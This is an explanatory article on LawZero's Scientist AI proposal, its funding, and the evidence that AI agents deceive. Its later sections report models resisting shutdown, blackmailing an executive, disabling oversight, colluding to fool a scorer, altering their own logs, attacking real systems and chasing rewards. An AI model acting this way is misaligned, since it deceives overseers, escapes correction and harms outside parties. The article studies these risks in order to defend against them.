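# LawZero's Scientist AI: an honest predictor meant to flag and block deceptive AI agents

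## What is Scientist AI, and what is it supposed to do?

Scientist AI is a design for an AI system that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true and has no aims of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal, is developing it under Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. It would first be used to check other AI systems. Before one of them acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the software around it would block the action if that probability was too high. LawZero expects scientists to use it later to generate and weigh hypotheses.

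Scientist AI is a research programme, and nobody uses it yet. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported in July that LawZero had not decided what form an eventual product would take. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### How today's models are made

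The proposal is a reaction to the way companies build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* divides the process into two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a developer takes a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and runs it on a large fraction of everything people have ever digitised. The network predicts the next word at each point in a text, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The result is a very knowledgeable imitator of human writing.

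The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The network produces an answer or an action, which receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use problems whose answers a computer can check, so that the model learns to write out its reasoning first. They also use practical tasks that require software tools. To train the model to give responses that people approve of, they use scores from human raters or from a second model that has learned to predict the raters' scores.

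Much of this training now aims at AI agents, systems that plan and take actions toward a goal with little human intervention. An agent can buy a train ticket online, for example, while a chatbot only tells its user which trains are running. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree and break it into three properties. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal, such as a chess program's preference for winning. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. In their view, an AI system needs all three to pose a risk of escaping human control, so removing any one would eliminate most of that risk.

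They define deception as misleading in order to achieve a goal, so a false answer alone is not enough. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because its training texts had it wrong has made a mistake. A coding agent fits the definition if it reports passing tests it never ran because reports of success earned reward during training. In the September post, Bengio answers the objection that software has no intentions by saying that phrases like "in order to" are shorthand for a mechanism, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight. A system shaped by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing whatever the training rewarded, and people can use that description to predict its outputs whether or not it has any experiences.

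### Predicting without acting

Bengio's remedy is to keep the intelligence, remove the goal-directedness and cut the affordances to almost nothing. Scientist AI would only estimate the probability that a statement is true in a given context. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives examples such as whether a drug will treat a lung disease and whether running a piece of source code will create a security risk. If training worked perfectly, each question would have exactly one correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects. Real training is imperfect, and much of the argument over the design concerns what could happen as a result.

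In *Introducing LawZero*, the blog post that launched the organisation, Bengio compares today's models to an actor who has learned to imitate or please people, including sociopaths. Scientist AI, he writes, would be more like a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

The comparison makes most sense in terms of each system's output. If a language model correctly predicts what a liar would write next and prints its prediction, it prints a lie. A system that outputs probabilities can model the liar just as well, but its output would be something like a 90% chance that this person will say the money is safe and a 5% chance that the money is safe. So the comparison supports the modest claim that understanding deceivers is different from deceiving.

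The psychologist analogy does not show that any training method will produce such a system. Human psychologists have careers and loyalties, and some of them lie. Bengio has in mind a "selfless idealized" scientist, and whether a neural network can be made into one is an open question. People could also misuse the system. It would have to model manipulation well in order to recognise it, and the 2025 paper lists bioweapon design and tailored propaganda among the things a user might extract from it. The paper also points out that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers.

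In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong, but it depends on the data, the starting assumptions and the type of model, and never on the effects the answer would have.

### Prior, posterior and calibration

These probabilities come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent inside a company is about to run a script that might leak customer records, and 2% of such scripts do. That 2% is the prior, the probability before anyone examines this script. A check then shows that the script contacts an unfamiliar server, which 90% of leaking scripts and 10% of harmless ones do.

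Out of 1,000 scripts, 20 leak, and 18 of those contact an unfamiliar server. Another 980 are harmless, and 98 of those contact one too. So 116 scripts show the warning sign and 18 of them leak:

P(leak | unfamiliar server) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.16

That 16% is the posterior, the probability after the evidence. It is almost eight times the prior, and the script is still probably harmless.

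In the 2025 proposal, the same rule applies to theories about how the world works. A theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed data. The prior favours short theories, falling exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of all the theories, using their posterior weights.

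The averaging matters for safety. If two theories are equally short and fit the data equally well, but one gives an action a 60% chance of causing harm and the other gives it no chance, the average is 30%. Ordinary training can settle on either theory, and the resulting network might then estimate the risk as zero. No computer can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that researchers had tried the methods for doing this only on short theories in narrow domains.

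A forecaster is calibrated if, of all the statements it rates at 16%, about 16% turn out to be true. The 2025 paper gives two examples of poor calibration from football. A pundit hedges too much to protect their reputation, while someone who knows nothing about the game feels certain that the team with the star player will win. Calibration alone does not make a model honest. A model could be perfectly calibrated about what people will write and still repeat their errors and lies, so LawZero plans to rewrite its training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true".

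### One query from start to finish

The 2026 design has four parts. The Predictor is the trained core, which gives the probability that a statement is true in a given context. The Explainer proposes further statements that, if true, would help explain the case. The scaffold is ordinary code, open to audit, that calls the Predictor and any other tools and determines what to release. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the harm a proposed action or answer would cause, and blocks the action or answer if the estimate is above a threshold.

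When the agent submits the script, the scaffold turns it into a query. The context contains the agent's instructions, the code and the server's address, and the statement to assess is "running this script will leak customer records". The Predictor can return a number immediately, which Bengio and colleagues liken to fast human intuition.

The system can instead take the slower route through the Explainer, which might propose the statement "this server belongs to the company's backup supplier". This is a latent variable, a statement that nobody has observed to be true or false but whose truth would help to explain what people did observe. Suppose the Predictor gives it a probability of 70%, and puts the chance of a leak at 2% if it is true and 50% if it is false. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.50, or about 16%. The real design would average over a small set of sampled statements,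 and it could show them to a person as the reasons behind the estimate.

The Explainer does not have to be trustworthy, because the Predictor still has to assign a probability to each statement it proposes, and a misleading one should carry little weight. Fornasiere and colleagues place this design in an older tradition in computer science, in which a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. The system's neutrality therefore depends almost entirely on the Predictor.

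Next the guardrail compares the predicted harm if the script runs with the predicted harm if it does not. If the difference is too large, the scaffold blocks the script and can do something safer instead, such as asking a person. Bengio told the World Economic Forum's podcast in January 2026 that humans should set the threshold, just as they decide what accident risk is acceptable in a nuclear plant. The guardrail also covers Scientist AI's own answers. If releasing a probability would be too dangerous, the scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

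LawZero is starting with the guardrail because stopping a bad action requires only a forecast. In an interview published in May 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Bengio contrasted this guardrail with the monitors that companies already use. Some are small classifiers, which a more capable agent might fool. Others are full language models trained in much the same way as the agents they watch, and he compared these to a prison guard who can be corrupted. It is less clear how capable a guardrail has to be. According to the 2025 paper, it must be at least as capable as the system it guards, but Bengio said in the interview that it could use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. Both can be true only if specialisation compensates for the reduced computing power, which would need to be tested.

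### From February 2025 to July 2026

The February 2025 paper was the first full statement of the proposal, and it contains no equations. It describes a "world model" that generates theories of cause and effect and an "inference machine" that uses them to answer questions. These are roughly the roles that the Explainer and the Predictor have now. The paper proposes using the system to help scientists, to act as a guardrail on AI agents, and to help researchers build smarter AI systems more safely. In the short term the team would adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail, and in the long term it would train a new system from scratch, without using reinforcement learning or training it to imitate people.

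When LawZero launched that June, it described Scientist AI in the same terms, as a system that learns to understand the world rather than act in it (LawZero, 2025). In January 2026, Bengio said in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin", though he admitted that few people working on catastrophic AI risk shared his view. He later credited the change mostly to about eight months of mathematical work turning his intuitions into precise conditions.

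That work became the safety paper of July 2026, which proves that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The accompanying announcement, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes this as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. The paper gives requirements for rewriting the training data but no finished algorithm.

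Bengio has also shifted his emphasis toward agents. In his launch post, he mentioned safe agents as something to explore eventually. By the spring of 2026 he was describing an agent built from the Predictor as the next step after the guardrail, and he told 80,000 Hours that his earlier talks had focused too much on the non-agentic side. He also agreed in that interview that the plan was to build a "scrappy" early version soon. He expected it to be good enough for a first guardrail, but said the mathematics probably would not apply to it because it would not meet all the conditions.

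## Who runs LawZero, and who pays for it?

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 (Booth, 2025, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Private donors paid for its first year. In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments promised it up to C$300 million, several times what it had previously reported raising.

LawZero grew out of Mila, the Québec AI institute that Bengio also founded. Mila supported LawZero while it was being set up, and many of LawZero's researchers still have ties there, according to Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

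The name comes from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Asimov's original three laws required a robot to protect individual people, obey orders and preserve itself, in that order of priority. He later added a "zeroth" law that outranks the others, under which a robot may not harm humanity or let humanity come to harm through inaction. The zeroth law fits LawZero's mission better than it fits the design of Scientist AI. Asimov's robots have to work out for themselves what is good for humanity and then act on it, and Bengio wants to leave out that kind of agency. Scientist AI would only estimate the harm, and people would set the limit on how much is acceptable.

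LawZero has said it chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures". A company that sells AI agents faces market pressure from its investors because it loses money when a guardrail blocks useful work or a safety problem delays a release. A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay, but it still has to raise money, and its funders may have interests of their own.

### The first donors

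At its launch LawZero had about US$30 million and some 15 researchers. The donors were:

- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype
- Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy
- Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025
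- the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology

Some reports give the launch funding as $40 million, which is almost certainly the same amount in Canadian dollars. One US dollar was worth about C$1.37 at the time, so US$30 million was about C$41 million.

Part of Tallinn's support came through intermediaries. LawZero credits him together with the charity Founders Pledge and a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In a donor-advised fund, a charity legally owns the donated money, and the donor recommends where the charity should send it.

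Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero's total funding had passed US$35 million by late August 2025. The Gates Foundation had just awarded LawZero a grant to develop new benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and algorithms. LawZero did not disclose the amount. It can't be worked out from the rise of about US$5 million in total funding since June, because other donors may also have given money since then.

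NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors used to train large AI models, has since become a supporter too. A headline on LawZero's home page announces this but doesn't give an amount. The support could be cash, computing time, engineers' help or a mix, and these would create different kinds of dependence. A lab can spend a cash grant with any supplier, but free access to one company's hardware is harder to replace once the lab has built its software around it.

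### The Canadian and German commitment

Canada and Germany's interest in LawZero became public in February 2026, when the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. The alliance is meant to make both countries less dependent on foreign technology.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 19 February at a side event to an international AI summit in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Such a letter records a plan to reach an agreement and usually does not oblige anyone to pay. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero was starting a fundraising campaign to grow to more than 200 staff. It could not yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa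 or in total.

The figure was announced on 16 September 2026 at the ALL IN conference in Montreal. LawZero (2026) described it as a commitment of up to C$300 million. Riehl made a stronger claim, that the organisation "has secured" C$300 million. LawZero could receive less, because the figure is a maximum and a commitment is only a promise of future payment. LawZero's home page also omits the C before the dollar sign, and a reader who assumed US dollars would overestimate the sum by more than a third at 2025 exchange rates.

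Germany is to pay C$150 million, half of the C$300 million total. The news agency AFP converted Germany's share to €100 million in a report carried by Unternehmen-Heute, *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. According to Germany's digital ministry, the German money will support research and development at LawZero's new German site, and LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin. AFP gave no payment schedule, end date or other conditions. It is hard to tell how large the commitment is without knowing how long it lasts, since C$300 million would fund a much larger laboratory over three years than over ten.

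The money will pay for a larger international research team and computing. LawZero will set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with Hypertec and 5C, two Canadian data-centre companies. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reported that only part of LawZero's computing capacity would be in Canada, and did not say where the rest would be. Hypertec and 5C already had ties to Mila, LawZero's parent institute, as its partners in a $250 million campus and research hub in LaSalle, a borough of Montreal.

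LawZero says it needs this computing power to do its research at scale. How much it needs depends on which version of Scientist AI it is building. The short-term plan, adapting an existing model into a guardrail, is fairly cheap because another organisation has already paid for the pretraining. Training a new Predictor from scratch means paying for pretraining too, possibly many times while the team finds out what works.

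If LawZero had 200 employees and each cost C$250,000 a year, an invented figure that includes salary, benefits and office space, it would spend C$50 million a year on staff. The full C$300 million would then last six years with nothing left for computers, and every large training run would shorten that. C$300 million is also very small compared with the budgets of the leading AI companies.

Both governments described the project as a matter of control as well as safety. Solomon said it would help ensure the next generation of AI is built "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". His German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, presented it as an alternative to autonomous agents that people might be unable to control. LawZero is therefore partly an industrial project for both governments, which could count a data centre in Canada or a laboratory in Berlin as a success even if the Predictor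 never worked.

### Who makes the decisions

Bengio is LawZero's co-president and scientific director, and the first author of both main papers on Scientist AI. Sam Ramadori is the other co-president and the executive director. He was previously chief executive of BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that uses AI to run heating and cooling systems in buildings. Catherine Saine was vice-president of development and operations in February 2026, when she answered questions about the fundraising campaign.

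LawZero announced a board and a global advisory council in January 2026. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. The other members named in Goldman's article that month were Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The backgrounds of Eitel (philanthropy), Cuéllar (law and foreign policy) and Harari (history) are useful for deciding who should get access to a powerful system. The board would have to rely on Bengio's team or outside experts to judge whether the mathematics is right.

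Patriquin still called LawZero a "small team" in July 2026, a year after its launch. Reaching the target of more than 200 would mean growing to over 13 times the original 15 researchers. Growth on that scale usually changes how an organisation works, because most of its staff will have joined after the main design decisions.

### How independent is it?

LawZero has mostly relied on its nonprofit status to answer worries about outside influence. Nobody owns shares in LawZero, so it has no shareholders who can demand a return. Nonprofit status gives weaker protection against pressure from a large donor, who can stop giving. It also does not guarantee that an organisation will stay out of the market. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a profit-making subsidiary four years later because it needed more capital.

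Several of the first donors have ties to the companies whose agents LawZero hopes to check. In 2021, Tallinn led the first large investment round in Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Schmidt and Moskovitz took part. This is weak evidence of a conflict of interest, because all three had been funding work on AI risk for years and an investor in Anthropic might welcome a better guardrail. But LawZero may one day have to report that a company's agent is too dangerous to use, and people will trust that finding more if LawZero's funders have no stake in the company. The same concern applies to NVIDIA, whose sales depend on AI companies continuing to build larger systems.

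The bigger change is that governments could become LawZero's main funders. LawZero had raised US$35 million by August 2025, or about C$48 million at the June 2025 exchange rate. If Canada and Germany paid the full C$300 million and nobody else gave more, the two governments would have supplied about 86% of the total. Their share will be lower if other donors have given since August 2025 or if the governments pay less than the maximum.

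LawZero has also changed how it describes itself. It previously cited pressure from both governments and markets as its reason for being a nonprofit. Its home page now thanks its "government partners" and says it is insulated from market pressures, but doesn't mention governments. This may just be an editor's choice, but the newer wording is more accurate, because a change of government in either country could put half of the commitment at risk, and a ministry that pays for a Berlin laboratory will expect work done there.

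Splitting the commitment between two countries helps somewhat, because neither could cut off all of the public money alone. An independent board helps if it is willing to refuse a funder's request. That willingness could matter a good deal if the research succeeds, since an army or intelligence service would have obvious uses for a system that forecasts the effects of an action better than people can. Publishing the research also helps, because outsiders can check proofs and repeat tests regardless of who paid for them, though they cannot check results that LawZero keeps to itself.

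Funders may also expect too much. LawZero's home page describes Scientist AI in the present tense, as a system that "operates without hidden goals or preferences" and offers strong safety guarantees. But LawZero does not plan to demonstrate its first working products until 2027, and the July 2026 paper proves its result only under stated assumptions. A minister or donor who reads only the home page could easily think the main scientific problem is already solved.

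## Why does Bengio expect AI agents to deceive?

Bengio expects AI agents to deceive even though developers don't want them to. One reason is how companies train them, first to imitate human text and then with reinforcement learning. The other is that staying in operation and gaining resources would help an agent achieve almost any goal.

### Imitation, reward and the off switch

Bengio argues that a network trained to imitate human writing also picks up some of the writers' goals, and that self-preservation is a pervasive theme in that writing. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* links humans' general desire not to die to cases where AI models have resisted shutdown. The resistance may have other causes. To continue a story about a shipwreck, a network has to predict what a drowning sailor will do, but this ability doesn't show how an agent built on the network will respond when someone switches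 it off.

Reinforcement learning puts more direct pressure on a system to deceive, because it scores an answer or action by its results. Bengio describes the trained system as approximately searching for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, a search that improves with a larger model and longer training. The goals are often vague. For example, a human rater may approve of flattery or of a report that leaves out bad news.

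Bengio and colleagues describe two ways an agent can end up with the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the developer rewards something slightly different from what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, the network learns a different goal that happened to produce the right behaviour during training. Either could lead to reward tampering, in which an agent takes control of the mechanism that scores it. They cite a 2022 result that, when tampering is feasible, an agent maximises its reward by tampering and then protecting itself. The result doesn't establish how closely a real network resembles a perfect maximiser.

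The claim about staying in operation is the instrumental-goals argument, and a little algebra shows how it works. Suppose someone will press an agent's off switch with probability g, and the agent can lower that to f by interfering. Let U be the value of staying on, measured by the agent's own goal, and P the value of going off. Leaving the switch alone is worth gP + (1 − g)U, and interfering is worth fP + (1 − f)U. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

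gain from interfering = (g − f)(U − P)

The gain is positive whenever the agent can achieve more while running. If g is 90%, f is 10%, U is 1 and P is 0.2, the gain is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This calculation doesn't include survival among the agent's goals. The same reasoning applies to lying. If people would switch the agent off once they learned what it was doing, misinforming them makes that less likely.

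In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines a more general theorem of this kind by Elliott Thornley. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the outcomes that follow, not about whether it has interfered with the switch. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. In the algebra, that respect would subtract an amount c from the value of interfering, so the agent would interfere only if (g − f)(U − P) were greater than c. He adds that a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, so the argument needs further assumptions in the cases that matter most.

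Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether training can make c large and reliable. Bengio reasonably worries that a value of c large enough for one model might be too small for its successor. A more capable agent can do more with its time, which raises U, and is better at interfering, which lowers f.

### One mechanism for flattery and deception

LawZero uses the term implicit agency for goal-directed behaviour that training produced but no designer specified. Agency is explicit when a programmer puts a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until the task is done. Anyone can read that loop in the code, whereas an implicit goal exists only in the network's billions of numbers, which researchers still cannot read reliably.

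LawZero treats sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a special case of implicit agency. Suppose a rater scores a reply that praises a weak business plan higher than an accurate one. Training then makes the praise more likely. Similarly, suppose an automated checker scores an agent higher for reporting success than for admitting failure, and can't tell whether the report is true. Training then makes false reports of success more likely. In both cases, training favours an output for its effect on the evaluator. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes this as training models to "care" about the consequences of their outputs.

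OpenAI encountered the flattery half of the problem in 2025. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT, and later acknowledged that its changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Sycophancy is still common on some subjects. Anthropic found it in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026.

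Flattery could also be just a habit. If raters reward agreeable phrases often enough, a model will use more of them without keeping track of the rater. Such a habit would not lead to a plan to hide something. To connect flattery with strategic deception, Bengio needs evidence that models adjust their behaviour to what they predict an evaluator will reward.

### Do models follow the grader?

As long as scores match what developers want, a model that does whatever scores well will behave the same as one that does what its developers want. In a well-known example, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, which looked the same as seeking the coin until the coin was placed elsewhere.

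*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is seeking reward or doing what its developers want. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

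| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The early version's figures are harder to interpret because both sets of documents cut promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general. A second experiment avoids that problem by using coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices changed little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders.

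The team also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the unmodified model.

This is the best evidence for Bengio's account of reinforcement learning, because the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader and measured the effect. The evidence covers coding tasks and versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, and the size of the trend varies between evaluations. It also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as doing so whether it pursues approval as an end in itself or uses approval to protect some other aim, though only the second kind has a hidden agenda.

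### Do models try to stay switched on?

Self-preservation has drawn more attention than reward-seeking, but the evidence for it is weaker. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus complied with harmful requests, and its written reasoning showed that it did so to avoid what researchers had threatened to do if it refused. In another study that year, researchers told several models to reach a goal "at all costs" and put obstacles in their way. Some of the models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

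In 2025 Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Models from Google and OpenAI also used blackmail, according to LawZero, which concedes that such tests had contrived elements. Claude stopped blackmailing the executive when the researchers told it to put ethical principles first.

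The blackmail test cannot show whether a model is playing a role or has a general drive to survive. A sceptic can say that the test resembles a thriller, with a deadline and a guilty secret, and that a network trained on fiction has learned how such stories usually continue. Bengio could accept nearly all of this, because he also argues that models learn such patterns from human writing. If the model is playing a role, the behaviour should depend on dramatic cues and disappear in an ordinary office, whereas a general drive to survive would show up wherever someone threatened a shutdown.

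Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues used a much more mundane setting in experiments they ran in 2025 and published in 2026, which Thorstad reviews. They gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

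An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. Thorstad notes that no model could have caused significant harm in this task, and that the remaining problem was mostly with one of the 13 models.

A follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team is stronger evidence against the self-preservation reading. When the team told three leading models exactly how to comply, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained that the shutdown was meant to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model with a survival drive should have resisted more in that case. The result fits better with the explanation that models keep working on a task because their instructions conflict.

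### The summer of 2026

Bengio's September 2026 post responds to incidents that affected real companies. In the largest, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the exercises can't be solved in the intended way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages and began cooperating to cheat.

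Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

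At least 20% of the agents in the records the investigators examined showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained altered entries, all of them small tests. This is deception under Bengio's definition, which is misleading to achieve a goal. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said their target was the scorer, not a human. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Those agents used one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators warn that its summaries may have been too charitable.

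Part of this story closely fits Bengio's argument that agents with overlapping goals have reason to cooperate, since these agents shared the goal of getting a passing score. His argument fits less well with the agents that ran experiments to give the group information, even though doing so would probably ruin their own chance of passing. An agent pursuing only its own score would not do that. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may explain their willingness to help.

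There is also some evidence of agents seeking resources. According to LawZero, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that they had found one of their agents using company processors to mine cryptocurrency. This is a single case and its cause is unclear, but if the instrumental-goals argument is right, we would expect agents to acquire money and computing power.

### Recklessness without concealment

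Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a good test of the diagnosis because it describes serious harm and looks for the motives behind it. The company found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other incidents as severe.

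In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the system as real for about 1% of its actions.

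Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning: the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. When researchers replayed part of the incident, the model seemed to be carrying on with what it had started rather than following a concealed plan. It stopped uploading the package by its original route when they stated unambiguously that the target was on the public internet. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

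Another incident is direct evidence against a general survival drive. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to abort the task eight times. It started breaking into outside systems only after a fault prevented it from quitting. Ending a task is much less serious than permanent deletion, so the incident does not rule out self-preservation in other circumstances.

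Some of the evidence about Mythos 5 is less reassuring. When researchers paused the replay and asked whether its actions might be doing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. When they presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read, it did so 27% of the time. Its answers also contradicted one another. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that claim in September because it had relied too much on the model's own account. It has commissioned an outside investigation by METR, which may change the explanation again.

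Bengio could reply that recklessness is enough for his argument. A model that ignores evidence of harm because heeding it would get in the way of solving an exercise is behaving as one would expect from goal-directed training. Mythos 5 looked for money online when a step in its plan required payment. This was an instrumental goal, though a small one tied to a single task. His more alarming forecasts depend on agents pursuing such goals across tasks and deceiving their overseers, which Anthropic did not find.

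### Could better training fix it?

LawZero argues that developers cannot reliably suppress a drive that training has built in. Anthropic's results give some reason for optimism. The company had removed several exercises from Mythos 5's training that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and it now calls the removal a mistake. It later trained an experimental version with a wider set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, that version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

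Newer models also do better in a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably all inflated, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the models also correctly described something about the situation as fake.

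These results count against a simple version of Bengio's forecast. He wrote in the abstract of a conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, that deceptive and self-preserving behaviour appears more often as AI systems get better at reasoning and planning. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than most of the models in Anthropic's comparison and behaves better than Mythos 5. Biased reasoning fell during reinforcement learning in Opus 5, while grader-following rose in the o3 experiments. What a training run rewards seems to matter at least as much as the amount of training. Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack also supports this. None of its eight ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had learned to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs.

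Ordinary alignment training may still not be enough. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows the grader will also do well on alignment tests if it can work out what they reward. Training can also improve behaviour in some settings but not others. The blogger thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, described an Anthropic study in which safety training on chat-style prompts produced good behaviour in chat, but misbehaviour continued in agentic tasks. More varied safety training helped. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

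### How much of the diagnosis holds up?

Reinforcement learning can make models pursue a grader's approval even when that conflicts with what their developers want. Controlled experiments support this, and the ExploitGym agents show how far it can go outside the laboratory. Those agents also deliberately tried to deceive an automated judge. It is reasonable to infer that similar agents would deceive a person who controlled their score, but neither of the summer investigations found them doing so.

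The role of imitation is much less certain. All of these models learned from human text before reinforcement learning, and none of these studies compares them with otherwise similar models that never learned from human text. The evidence for a lasting drive to survive is weak because the shutdown results changed so much with the wording of the instructions. Nobody has shown that the problem must get worse as models improve, or that developers can remove it only by abandoning current training methods.

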